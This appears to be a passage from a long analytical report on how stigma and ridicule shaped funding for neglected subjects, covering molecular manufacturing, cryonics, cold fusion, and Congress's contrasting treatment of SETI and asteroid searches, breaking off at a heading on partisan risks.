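
By then Drexler himself was trying to move the debate away from the grey goo scenario. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which the Institute of Physics announced under the headline "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarised the paper's argument that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines and that systems without them would be simpler and more efficient. He complained that talk of runaway replicators had hampered public debate and diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition.

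The factory Drexler now had in mind would run on prepared chemicals and make what its data files specified, unlike gray goo. He held that gray goo could arise only if someone deliberately designed it. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), which uses Drexler's newer name for molecular manufacturing, reports that he and Phoenix still considered such machines physically possible but thought other dangers were more likely and would come sooner.

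The most serious of these was cheap weapons. A factory could still build a second factory, and in *Nanosystems* Drexler had estimated that such production systems could double in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). At that rate one factory could become about 400 in a day, if the factories had enough raw material and made only more factories. A state with a short lead might then out-produce every rival, and a small group might make drones or centrifuges for enriching uranium. Exponential growth therefore remained on the risk agenda, but the concern was now deliberate use rather than an accident.

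The change of story did little to improve Drexler's standing with officials. A month after his article, the Royal Society's working group published its report, which dismissed molecular manufacturing and found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy points out that the report's two pages on the subject mostly concern the older idea of an assembler that picks up individual atoms, so it is unclear how far the criticism applies to the factory.

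### The review of 2006

Congress had asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, whether molecular self-assembly could make materials and devices. The council's committee held a workshop in February 2005 and concluded that it could make both, since manufacturers already used it to make membranes and simple medical sensors.

The committee then "elected", in the National Research Council's word, to take up the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products from many components with molecular precision. This was close to the study that the House had wanted and the final Act had left out. The committee had a technical reason for going further, because any serious study of simple self-assembly would soon lead to the broader question. Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a fatal mistake grows with the number of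 parts. If, to take an invented figure, one join in a thousand goes wrong, a product with 100 joins will come out right about 90% of the time, one with 1,000 joins about 37% of the time, and one with 10,000 joins only about once in 22,000 attempts. A manufacturer of anything complicated therefore has to sort parts, correct errors or restrict how the parts move, methods that engineers do not usually call self-assembly.

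Drexler's factories would have to work quickly, with very few errors and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee acknowledged that he had argued from accepted science that this was possible, and it identified no specific flaw in his calculations. But nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps, and a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could perform, or how accurately, quickly and efficiently they would work. It compared the research to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on reaching space by rocket, which turned out well, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

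In one relevant experiment, a group had used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move single atoms with a very sharp tip, to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. In another, a group had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. Both experiments were slow and extremely difficult. The committee wanted researchers to define the basic experimental steps towards the long-term goal and to outline "proof-of-principle" studies that would be useful in themselves. It advised funding people who could produce demonstrations linked to the theory. It left others to choose the experiments and proposed no budget.

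The same National Research Council committee narrowed its question about dangers. The Act had called for advice on self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence, among other things. In the preface, the committee called an assessment of the more futuristic topics, such as the use of nanotechnology to develop AI, "premature and speculative at best". It chose to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks", which meant environmental, health and safety risks. Its stated reason was that it considered only topics with at least some reliable data. That rule excludes nearly every warning about a technology that does not exist yet, whoever gives it. However, the committee also described the excluded topics as "popularized in science fiction", which has nothing to do with data and recalls what the chemists had said about Drexler.

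Drexler's side took part in this review. Peter Diamandis, who sat on the Foresight Institute's board, was a member of the committee, and several of Drexler's allies spoke at the workshop. Christine (presumably Peterson) guessed in the Foresight blog post *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* that Diamandis had played a big part in the chapter. Peterson's side liked the result and asked for funding from the Initiative to follow.

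### After the recommendation

Little money followed. Nine years later, Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort to develop atomically precise manufacturing, although scientists were doing related work, such as building structures from DNA, for nearer-term purposes. It also heard that academics who studied nanotechnology's ethics and regulation mostly worked on nanomaterials. Many of them knew about the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley and took it as a warning not to focus on the distant future. This is some of the best evidence that the association outlasted the quarrel, but it is only one informant's impression.

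The Foresight Institute, the largest of the small organizations still promoting atomically precise manufacturing, had revenue of $814,135 in 2013. Federal agencies spent about 140 times as much that year on the safety of nanomaterials. In 2022 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization in the effective altruism movement, still described investment in the technology as relatively small and efforts to shape its course as few. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) judged in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* that development was still at an early stage and largely confined to specialised fields, and complained that old, speculative papers still dominated the literature. The latest of these assessments dates from 2024, so they would miss any programme begun in 2025 or 2026.

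Opinions differ on why the field stayed small. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about feasibility and about how to proceed was stalling progress. Jones thought the science was simply very hard. He saw no concerted effort to limit funding, though he acknowledged that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble getting grants. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. That is under 1% of the $20.9 billion that Congress gave the Initiative between 2001 and 2015, so the government could have afforded it. Open Philanthropy's account relies heavily on Drexler's views, and its author had worked with him at Oxford, so its inclusion of Jones's dissent is more valuable.

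The risk side of the agenda also had a practical weakness. Drexler knew of no technical research programme for making molecular manufacturing safe, although such research already existed for AI. A toxicologist could ask for money to test nanotubes in mice and expect an answer in a year or two, but an official worried about desktop weapons factories in 2006 would have had trouble finding comparable research to fund.

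### Muehlhauser's diagnosis

Muehlhauser blamed the feuds over nanotechnology and cryonics (the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them) partly on early publicity and disparaging talk. He suggested that the publicity annoyed scientists in related fields, who saw unproven ideas getting more attention than their own research and in some cases wrongly assumed that the attention had brought in large sums. He also suggested that the advocates disparaged the people best placed to join them or help them get grants. In his account, the scientists then did boundary work to keep the advocates out.

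Drexler published a paper on molecular engineering in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before his popular book *Engines of Creation*. His full technical case did not appear until 1992, after the book had defined the subject, so for six years chemists who wanted to check the details had little to work with.

Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether the advocates' behaviour made much difference, and wrote that doubtful feasibility might entirely explain the slow growth of both fields. He had also talked to some of nanotechnology's early advocates, who may prefer to blame their own tactlessness than to accept that their machines would not work. His diagnosis fits the history well, but two failed fields with the same faults cannot show that the faults caused the failure. It would help to know how many brash, publicity-seeking fields succeeded.

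### How much did the association matter?

The National Research Council's advice to fund experiments led to no focused programme in nine years. This is some evidence against Drexler's reputation being the main obstacle, since an endorsement from such a respected body should then have helped. It is not strong evidence, because the endorsement was lukewarm and the discussion of Drexler's ideas filled about four pages of a 200-page report.

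Federal agencies worked with Foresight in 1998, and futurists testified to Congress as late as April 2003. By that December, after Joy's essay and Crichton's novel had made them embarrassing, they were absent from the Initiative's workshop on nanotechnology and society, and none appeared at the later hearings that Granqvist and Laurila studied. This timing is roughly what one would expect if association with a controversial movement reduced their access, although the exclusion was only partial, since several of Drexler's allies spoke at the National Research Council's workshop in 2005. The association cannot fully explain the lack of funding, because the government had not been funding assemblers before 2000 either, and Garfinkel's technical criticism dates from 1990.

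Nanoparticle toxicity, the natural comparison, did much better. It had more reputable advocates, but it also had evidence of lung scarring in rodents, a precedent in asbestos and products already on sale. Any of these could explain the difference. British and American scientists agreed that molecular manufacturing was unproven, which seems stronger evidence that their doubts were sincere, but their judgements were not fully independent. The Royal Society's group relied on the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who later reviewed the National Research Council's report before publication. No one can rerun these decisions with a different name attached to the proposal.

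Weak evidence probably kept molecular manufacturing from getting research money, and a better-liked founder probably wouldn't have changed that. Association with the movement probably explains most of the access that the futurists lost and much of the decision to drop the feasibility study. It may also have made the 2006 committee more willing to set aside the dangers that Congress had asked about. Those decisions cost the field little money, but they removed the cheapest chances to find out whether Drexler was right. In 2015, Open Philanthropy still knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of his idea.

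## What happens to scientists who study a disreputable subject?

Most of the people whom chemists kept out of nanotechnology's public programme came from outside chemistry. Working scientists can also be excluded for taking an interest in a subject their colleagues despise, and they have jobs and grants to lose. This happened over cryonics in cryobiology, the study of living things at low temperatures. It also happened in physics and chemistry over cold fusion, the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse in a bench-top device at room temperature.

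### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Much of the record comes from cryonicists. The fullest history is Mike Darwin's *Cold War* (1991). Darwin calls himself one of the "generals" on the cryonicists' side and warns readers about his prejudices. He bases some of his claims on minutes and letters, and others on informants he does not name.

Cryobiologists and cryonicists were on fairly friendly terms in the 1960s. The cryobiologist Armand Karow wrote a column for a New York cryonics society's newsletter and accepted its money for research on freezing rat hearts. By about 1970, according to Darwin, colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on the cryonicists' scientific advisory board to resign. Karow believed he had lost a place on the editorial board of the journal *Cryobiology* because of his association with cryonicists, and he told Darwin he had learned his lesson.

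The Society for Cryobiology, the field's professional body, made the exclusion formal on 15 September 1982. Section 2.04 of its new bylaws allowed two-thirds of the governors to refuse, suspend or expel anyone who engaged in or promoted "any practice or application of freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". Darwin says the members approved the bylaws by an overwhelming majority. The society removed the rule in December 2017. In its 2018 position statement, it treats the disposal of a body as a private choice but still calls cryonics "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

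Darwin also describes informal pressure. An unnamed manager at the company that made storage vessels for cryonicists told him that the company stopped supplying them after the society's president threatened a boycott. Darwin also says that in 1981 a supervisor threatened to fire a well-known organ researcher over his links to cryonics, and told him he would never get another federal grant if his beliefs became public. The researcher was already wearing his cryonics bracelet on his ankle to avoid comment.

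The evidence is better for what happened in 1985, because Darwin quotes the board's minutes. The board voted ten to none, with one abstention, to tell the journal's editor not to publish two abstracts on cooling dogs and replacing their blood. The work had nothing to do with freezing the dead, but cryonics organizations had sponsored it. According to the minutes, the board's reason was that publication would be "detrimental to the Society". The society's vice-president later said on television that reviewers had found that the work was not genuine science.

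Peter Mazur, one of the society's directors, wrote to its lawyer that he feared association with cryonics would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive members away. He was most troubled by publicly known cryonicists who submitted scientifically adequate work, and worried little about people who held the belief privately and otherwise behaved like ordinary cryobiologists. Mazur also thought cryonics had no scientific basis and disliked that cryonicists charged for it, but those objections would apply to private believers too. Since they caused him little concern, his main worry seems to have been public association with cryonics.

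Cryobiologists had little to gain by putting up with the embarrassment of being associated with cryonics. In 1974 one cryobiologist offered to test and improve the cryonicists' methods, but the cryonicists turned the proposal down because they couldn't pay for the work.

### Preserving organs without ice

Cryonicists and transplant surgeons both need a way to store a large organ in the cold without ice damage. One approach is vitrification, in which protective chemicals let the tissue solidify like glass, without ice crystals, but the chemicals can be toxic at the concentrations needed. Gregory Fahy, who did much to develop the method, was the society's treasurer in the mid-1980s and defended the rejected work on dogs.

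In 2002 a scientist cooled a rabbit kidney to −130°C, rewarmed it and transplanted it into a rabbit, where it worked for 48 days, according to IEEE Spectrum. Little else succeeded for the next decade. Then in 2014 Silicon Valley entrepreneurs founded the Organ Preservation Alliance, whose conferences and publications helped to attract more than $100 million in new cryobiology funding from US science agencies, the Defense Department, donors and others. Scientific American gave the shortage of transplant organs as the reason for the work, citing an estimate that 21 people die each day waiting for one.

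Darwin argues that cryobiologists harmed their own field by driving away funding and motivated recruits. He may be partly right, but preserving organs was evidently hard whoever worked on it. He reports that Britain's Medical Research Council closed its cryobiology unit, which had public money and no link to cryonics, because it had made no significant progress on organs in nearly 15 years.

Fahy's career did not suffer much in the end. The society gave him its Luyet Medal in 2016, while the rule was still in force, according to the Foresight Institute's *Gregory M. Fahy*. He was its president in 2022–2023, although he had helped to cryopreserve a man in 2014, as Biostasis' *Dr. Gregory Fahy on major evidence for human cryopreservation* records. The cryobiologists eventually honoured a man with cryonics ties while still rejecting cryonics, the reverse of what happened with phrenology, when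 scientists accepted some of its ideas but not its advocate.

### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference that they had produced fusion on a laboratory bench. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium (a heavier form of hydrogen), using an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Physicists were sceptical because nuclei repel one another strongly and normally fuse only at very high temperatures.

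Many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce Fleischmann and Pons's cold fusion result, including a group that used their equipment. Within months a US Department of Energy panel had recommended against further funding, and a year after the announcement the editor of *Nature* published a farewell to the subject. Some researchers kept reporting positive results but could not produce them reliably. One Italian group put its detectors under a mountain to block cosmic radiation and saw neutrons only occasionally.

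*Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022) uses the history of cold fusion to explain the reputation trap. A physicist may think there is a small chance that the effect is real. If she looks and finds nothing, her colleagues wonder why she spent years confirming what everyone already believed. If she finds something, they assume she made a mistake, because they regard cold fusion as pseudoscience. It is therefore sensible for her to work on something else. But when every physicist reasons this way, the only people left in the field are those nobody believes, and their results cannot reopen the question. Price points out that the reasoning for dismissing cold fusion is circular. Scientists ignore new experiments because the old ones failed, although a failed replication is only a provisional reason to reject a claim.

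In 2004 the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers, whom Price describes as rather sceptical, to assess the evidence for cold fusion. Only a third were even somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were occurring, and the review disappointed cold fusion researchers. But the panel agreed almost unanimously that funding agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. Researchers in the field complain that the money never came. Molecular manufacturing also failed to get funding after the National Research Council's review.

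### High stakes and limited attention

Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is more interested in the consequences of being wrong about cold fusion than in whether it works. Dismissing a true idea could deprive the world of a source of clean energy, or in other cases an early warning of catastrophe, while investigating a false one wastes some time and money. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's principle that people should demand less evidence before acting when a mistaken dismissal would be worse. Emergency rooms follow this principle when they admit patients who might be having a heart attack, many of whom turn out not to be. Price suggests that a 5% chance that cold fusion works would be more than enough to justify serious attention to it.

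His critics mostly accepted the principle but denied that cold fusion's chance was anywhere near 5%. Some invented figures show why the disagreement matters. Suppose a working device would be worth $1 trillion and a $10 million investigation would be sure to settle the question. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, the investigation has an expected value of $1 billion. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected value is $1 million, which is less than the investigation costs. No one can measure the chance, and enthusiasts for any neglected idea can claim that the stakes are huge, so a funder who looked only at the stakes would have no grounds for rejecting any of them.

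This is why critics say attention has to be rationed. A 2016 *New Scientist* editorial said the same of public money, arguing that private investors could take the risk and keep the rewards. Price replies that the editorial puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, and he proposes a large prize for the first reliable replication. A prize would cost a sponsor little if nobody won it, which answers much of the worry about money, but someone competent would still have to spend time checking the entries.

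Price's record gives the rationers some support. He bet several critics that at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device within three years. In 2019 three physicists judged that neither had, and Price conceded that there was evidence of dishonesty by one of the inventors, Andrea Rossi. The judges were more open to his weaker claim that the field deserved attention. Some of his critics had links to the rationalist community, which had itself taken up an unpopular subject, AI risk. He offered to introduce them to cold fusion researchers nearby, but they showed no interest.

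### Google reopens the case

From 2015 Google spent about $10 million re-examining cold fusion. The group included about 30 graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and staff scientists from Google, three universities and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *The Thunderbird Reactor*, Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, recalls that Google gave the scientists "a safe environment" for research that was unlikely to succeed, and that they kept a low profile and published only after checking one another's work.

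They published their findings in *Nature* as *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019). They tried to pack palladium with as much deuterium as the theory was thought to need, but could not keep the samples stable. They also bombarded palladium with pulses of deuterium ions and looked for tritium, a nuclear reaction product that earlier researchers had reported, but found none. Finally, they heated metal powders in hydrogen 420 times and saw no unexplained heat.

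Because the group never achieved the conditions that proponents consider essential, its null result is fairly weak evidence against cold fusion. Suppose someone had given cold fusion a 5% chance of being real and thought the project had a 30% chance of detecting a real effect. The null result should lower that person's estimate only to about 3.6%. The project produced useful by-products, including heat-measuring instruments that work under extreme conditions. The University of Maryland counted nine peer-reviewed papers and three preprints from the project.

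Public funding followed, although the experiments had found nothing. The European Union gave two projects about €9.7 million in total for 2020–2024. A US Navy laboratory organized tests with other government laboratories, and its chief scientist said that the *Nature* paper had prompted them. He recalled that people who had tried this before considered it "a career ender". In February 2023 ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for risky energy research, announced $10 million for eight projects on "low-energy nuclear reactions", the name most researchers now prefer (Nuclear News, *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions*, 2023). Texas Tech University received $1.15 million, partly to detect nuclear products for the other teams, which should make a positive result harder to dismiss as one laboratory's mistake. ARPA-E (2025) describes the planned measurements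 but gives no findings.

Berlinguette's laboratory, with help from a private foundation, reported a limited success in *Nature* in 2025. It fired deuterium ions into palladium, which causes some fusion by known physics, and then used electrochemistry to load more deuterium from the other side. The extra deuterium raised the fusion rate by 15%. The result does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, because the device uses far more energy than it produces (Physics World, *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target*, 2025). Berlinguette says that the subject has been readmitted to mainstream science. He has an interest in saying so, but the grants and the two papers in *Nature* support him at least in part.

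### Who can afford to go first

Association does the most harm to scientists who still need other people's approval for jobs, grants and publications. An established scientist with secure funding risks less, just as Oscar winners lost less work than others through links to blacklisted colleagues. Berlinguette already ran a laboratory when Google approached him, and the Navy's scientists thought that working in a government laboratory gave them more freedom. Price expects established scientists to protect younger ones. However, standing alone is not enough, and it did not protect Fleischmann, who was an established electrochemist.

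He had announced a sensational discovery, whereas Google's group reported finding nothing. Publishing a careful null result is probably the safest way for a scientist to return to a disreputable subject, because it shows competence without asking colleagues to change their minds. It also helps if the work is useful even when the main idea fails. Better instruments are useful in energy research, and better organ storage would be useful in medicine. The sponsor matters because ordinary grant review relies on the colleagues who disapprove. Google could ignore them, and the Defense Department could justify organ research without mentioning cryonics.

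These cases concern research subjects, and they apply only partly to warnings. Price and his co-founders had warnings in mind when they planned their centre in 2012. He said that some of the risks they wanted to study seemed "a bit flakey", and they decided to use Cambridge's reputation to make those subjects more respectable. The pressures on a scientist's career should be much the same whether the unpopular idea is a hazard or a source of energy. But there may be no experiment that can test a warning about a future technology, in which case a respected newcomer cannot settle the question or even produce a respectable null result. And while a false lead in energy research wastes a few million dollars, a false warning could lead to a ban on something valuable. Price's argument therefore supports studying a neglected warning much more strongly than it supports regulating because of one.

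Lawmakers are also freer than scientists to take up a disreputable subject, because they don't need a journal's approval. In 2003 the House voted for a study of molecular manufacturing, even though most chemists wanted to avoid the subject.

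## Why did the US Congress back asteroid searches and cancel the search for alien signals?

In the early 1990s, one group of astronomers wanted NASA to listen for radio signals from other civilizations, and another wanted it to look for asteroids that could hit the Earth. Each search would cost an average of about $12 million a year. Lawmakers dislike being laughed at, and *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) lists both searches among the subjects that suffer from a "giggle factor", where the public, politicians and other scientists often don't take the people who study them seriously. The Senate cancelled the search for signals in 1993. Congress kept asking for the asteroid search, and planetary defence (finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them) now has a budget of about $300 million a year.

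The comparison is imperfect because a search for alien signals is scientific research, not a warning about a danger, so nobody was less safe after the Senate cancelled it.

### Proxmire's Golden Fleece

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) began around 1960. Most searchers look for radio signals confined to a very narrow range of frequencies, because no known natural source produces them. In 1971 NASA asked astronomers for ideas, and they proposed an array of 1,000 radio telescopes. By 1978 the agency wanted a much smaller seven-year, $15 million search using existing antennas, and it requested $2 million to begin.

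That February Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin gave the project his Golden Fleece, a monthly award for wasteful spending. CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little* quotes a statement in which he accused NASA of trying to profit from the public's enthusiasm for *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*. Congress removed the $2 million a few months later.

NASA quietly carried on with SETI, spending $500,000 in 1980 and budgeting $1 million for 1981. When Proxmire found out, he proposed an amendment to forbid it. In his speech, which Cosmic Search's *Letters* (1982) reprints, he joked that it was hard enough to find intelligent life in Washington, but he also argued that a full search would cost at least $50.9 million over ten years. He cited the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that any civilization capable of sending signals would also have learned to travel between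 the stars, and so would already be here. He added that a civilization might have died out by the time its message reached the Earth. The senators managing the bill for the two parties accepted the amendment, and neither defended SETI.

The astronomer Carl Sagan then persuaded Proxmire that he was wrong, according to Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*. By 1988 NASA was ready to start searching again (Wright 2019, *Searches for Technosignatures*). Nobody had found any sign of aliens in the meantime, so the change seems to have come from Sagan's standing and some patient lobbying.

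### Bryan's amendment

SETI's recovery was still fragile in April 1992, when Representative John Duncan of Tennessee persuaded the House to strike $13.5 million for the programme from a NASA bill, calling it a "ridiculous luxury". In Veggeberg's *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*, congressional staff explained that a member could easily get into the newspapers by making fun of little green men.

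NASA began its search that October under a duller name, the High Resolution Microwave Survey. Despite the new name, Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada moved in September 1993 to delete the survey's $12.3 million from an $87 billion spending bill. Senators Barbara Mikulski, Phil Gramm and Jay Rockefeller made impassioned speeches for the survey, AIP reported, but the Senate sided with Bryan by 77 votes to 23. The survey was listening to distant stars, but Bryan said afterwards, "Not a single Martian has said take me to your leader," as Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018) recalls.

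Within three months the SETI Institute, a research organization in California, had raised $4.4 million from private donors, out of the $7.3 million it needed to continue until mid-1995, according to Reason's *E.T., Phone Earth*. Large donors included William Hewlett and David Packard, Gordon Moore of Intel and Paul Allen of Microsoft. Allen later gave $30 million for a dedicated array of telescopes, and the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million over ten years. But private funding produced few new researchers. Wright counted only five people in the United States who had ever earned a doctorate in the physical sciences for work mainly on SETI.

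Little federal support returned. Bryan let NASA know that its whole budget would be at risk if SETI appeared in it again. Jill Tarter, the cancelled survey's project scientist, told Nextgov that SETI became "the four-letter S-word" at headquarters. NASA awarded 11 grants in the field from 1994 to 2024, worth $4.2 million in all, according to *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026). That was 0.0007% of the agency's appropriations.

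In 2018 a House bill proposed $10 million a year for two years to look for "technosignatures", a newer term for any detectable sign of technology. A Democratic opponent of the bill complained about money for "searching for space aliens", and the provision never became law. NASA opened some grant programmes to the subject in 2019, and one of its officials said the new word provoked fewer "antibodies" at the agency. In 2022 NASA restricted its main programme for research on planets around other stars to proposals that chiefly advance the study of those planets, which excludes most SETI.

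### The Spaceguard survey

Astronomers had described the danger from asteroids by 1941, and almost everyone ignored them. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported a layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in Italian rocks 65 million years old. They argued that an asteroid about six miles wide had brought the iridium and wiped out the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on the present danger the next year, but its findings were never published as a report. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, looked into whether NASA had suppressed the findings and concluded that the report never appeared because the workshop's chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work to finish it.

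Some scientists were wary of the subject. In 1988 the organizers of a conference on mass extinctions at first rejected a paper by Clark Chapman and David Morrison on the modern hazard of asteroid impacts, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the dinosaurs, but they later allowed a poster.

Congress was more receptive. In 1989 an asteroid passed fairly near the Earth, and an exaggerated NASA press release made headlines around the world. The professional society of aerospace engineers lobbied for a better search, and in 1990 the House science committee, under George Brown, directed NASA to study how to find and deflect such asteroids. Morrison chaired the first study, which produced *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992). The name came from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, so a link to science fiction evidently did not rule out political support. Morrison's committee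 proposed six telescopes that would, within 25 years, find about 90% of Earth-crossing asteroids more than a kilometre wide.

Don Yeomans, one of its members, recalled that "People would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'" in an interview quoted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013). Chapman, also a member, thought the giggle factor was part of why NASA wanted almost nothing to do with the subject. When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids, columnists made fun of him.

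The second study caused a different kind of embarrassment. In January 1992 the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory hosted a workshop on deflecting asteroids. Edward Teller, who had championed the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, attended with his protégé Lowell Wood. Many participants proposed using missile defence technology against small objects that, according to Chapman, burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. The organizers kept reporters out, and the press concluded that weapons scientists were looking for work after the Cold War. Chapman asked the organizers to remove him as a co-author of the workshop's report.

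NASA sent Congress brief versions of both studies, printed few copies and issued no press release. It had reportedly found $1.5 million for searches, but less than $500,000 remained by the time it made the grants in 1993. So when the Senate cancelled SETI that year, the asteroid searches had very little funding to cut. Congress had backed them in words, but even that support was narrow. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told the House committee that ten years earlier there had been very little recognition or support outside the committee.

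### From Jupiter to DART

In July 1994 the fragments of a comet, Shoemaker–Levy 9, crashed into Jupiter and left black marks as large as the Earth, visible through a small telescope. Before the last fragment fell, Congress had asked NASA for a plan to catalogue comets and asteroids whose orbits cross the Earth's. Representative George Brown's committee wanted all those more than a kilometre wide catalogued within ten years, according to *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison 1999).

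Shoemaker's working group estimated that a ten-year survey would cost about $60 million. NASA delivered the plan in August 1995 but advised against starting because money was short, and Congress held no hearings. By then Republicans had taken control of the House, and Brown had lost his chairmanship.

Interest revived in March 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028 and withdrew the warning a day later. Two films about impacts came out that summer. At a hearing in May, members of both parties criticized NASA for neglecting the hazard. The agency promised to find 90% of near-Earth objects over a kilometre wide within ten years and to roughly double its spending on searches, which had been under $2 million a year. By 2003 NASA reported good progress and had asked a team what to do about smaller objects. In 2005 Congress set a second goal of finding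 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across.

Setting goals did not bring in much money. Spending stayed between $3 million and $5 million a year until 2010. It then rose to about $20 million because the Obama administration planned to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. In its 2014 budget request, NASA asked for twice as much, $40 million, to help find a small asteroid that it could move into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. Funding roughly tripled to $150 million in 2019 to pay for the spacecraft DART, which would also provide work for a Maryland laboratory that had no other planetary missions coming up. In 2022 DART hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit, the first such test.

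Most of the money now goes to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find the smaller objects. It was still under construction in October 2026, according to NASA (2026), and may launch in autumn 2027. Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* reports that a witness at a House hearing expected it to reach the 140-metre goal in 10 to 12 years. Planetary defence had become so secure that the Trump administration proposed a small increase for it, to $304.2 million, while seeking to cut planetary science by almost a third, to $1,891.3 million (NASA, *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement*, 2025). Congress gave NEO Surveyor alone $300 million, more than the administration had asked for, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee has recommended $283.7 million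 for the telescope for 2027.

### Which differences mattered?

The two subjects differed in at least six ways. Because there are only two cases, each difference fits the outcome equally well, but the dates and amounts weaken some of the explanations.

| Difference | Why it might explain the outcome | Evidence that it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | Asteroids have left craters and a layer of iridium, while nobody has found a sign of aliens | The hazard was in print by 1941, and Congress first acted in 1990 |
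| A visible event | People watched a comet hit Jupiter | Congress asked for a study four years earlier, and NASA still declined a full survey a year later |
| A countable goal | Astronomers can say when they have found 90% of large asteroids | Morrison's committee proposed such a goal in 1992, and NASA did little until 1998 |
| Modest cost | Small sums attract little opposition | SETI's annual cost was about the same as Spaceguard's |
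| Sponsors with standing | Brown chaired the House science committee | Three prominent senators defended SETI and lost |
| Disreputable company | UFO believers made SETI look silly | Weapons laboratories made asteroid defence look self-serving |

Cost is the easiest explanation to dismiss for why Congress preferred Spaceguard. The proposed telescopes would have cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, an average of $12 million a year over 25 years, compared with $12.3 million a year for SETI. NASA actually spent far less on asteroids in the 1990s, which may have protected the searches, since a senator gains little by cutting $500,000.

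Lack of evidence was a fair objection to SETI, but it applied equally to the search for simple alien life. Nobody has found an alien microbe either, yet NASA founded an astrobiology institute in 1998 and has since spent many millions of dollars on that search. Microbes may well be easier to find, at least in our own solar system, but that would justify a smaller budget for SETI, hardly a ban on mentioning it. The giggle factor probably did real damage here, reinforced by Bryan's threat.

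Asteroid searches were also useful even if they found no threat. If the Spaceguard telescopes had found three-quarters of the dangerous objects and none was on course to hit the Earth, the risk would have fallen to a quarter of its previous level. A SETI search that finds nothing is much less useful to a government. Margot's team observed more than 70,000 stars and traced all 100 million candidate signals to human technology. This result limits how common powerful transmitters can be, but no official would act differently because of it.

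Opponents seem to have mattered more than sponsors. SETI regained its funding after Sagan persuaded Proxmire to stop opposing it, and lost it again when Bryan took over as its leading opponent. Asteroid searches had sceptics inside NASA, but apparently no one in Congress campaigned against them.

The asteroid search also gained more from its association with the weapons laboratories than SETI did from its association with UFO believers. The laboratories invited suspicion, but the military had telescopes, and by mid-1998 one programme using Air Force technology was making more than half of the world's discoveries of near-Earth objects. Astronomers could also support the search while opposing the bombs. This was roughly Sagan's position. He took the hazard seriously but worried that a technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. SETI could not separate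 itself from flying saucers in the same way, because both concerned aliens.

The comet's crash into Jupiter is the best evidence that ridicule had held the asteroid hunters back. Astronomers had good estimates of the danger by 1990, and Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times as often as the Earth, so they learned almost nothing new from the crash about the Earth's chances. Yet Yeomans and Chapman both remember it as the point when people began to take the threat seriously. It was persuasive because people could watch it for themselves and didn't have to trust an astronomer's calculation. But other things had changed at about the same time. In 1991 geologists had recognized a crater in Mexico as the one left by the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and early in 1994 *Nature* had published Chapman and Morrison's analysis of the hazard.

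## What happens when a risk becomes identified with one political party?

Ridicule of the search for alien signals came from both parties. Senators Proxmire and Bryan were Democrats and Representative Duncan was a Republican, so voters could not have relied on party loyalty to decide what to think of the search. By contrast, Democrats became the main advocates of action on climate change, and the claim that COVID-19 came from a Chinese laboratory became identified with Donald Trump. Comparing a risk associated with Democrats and one associated with Republicans helps to separate the effects of partisanship from the habits of either party.

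### American opinion on climate change

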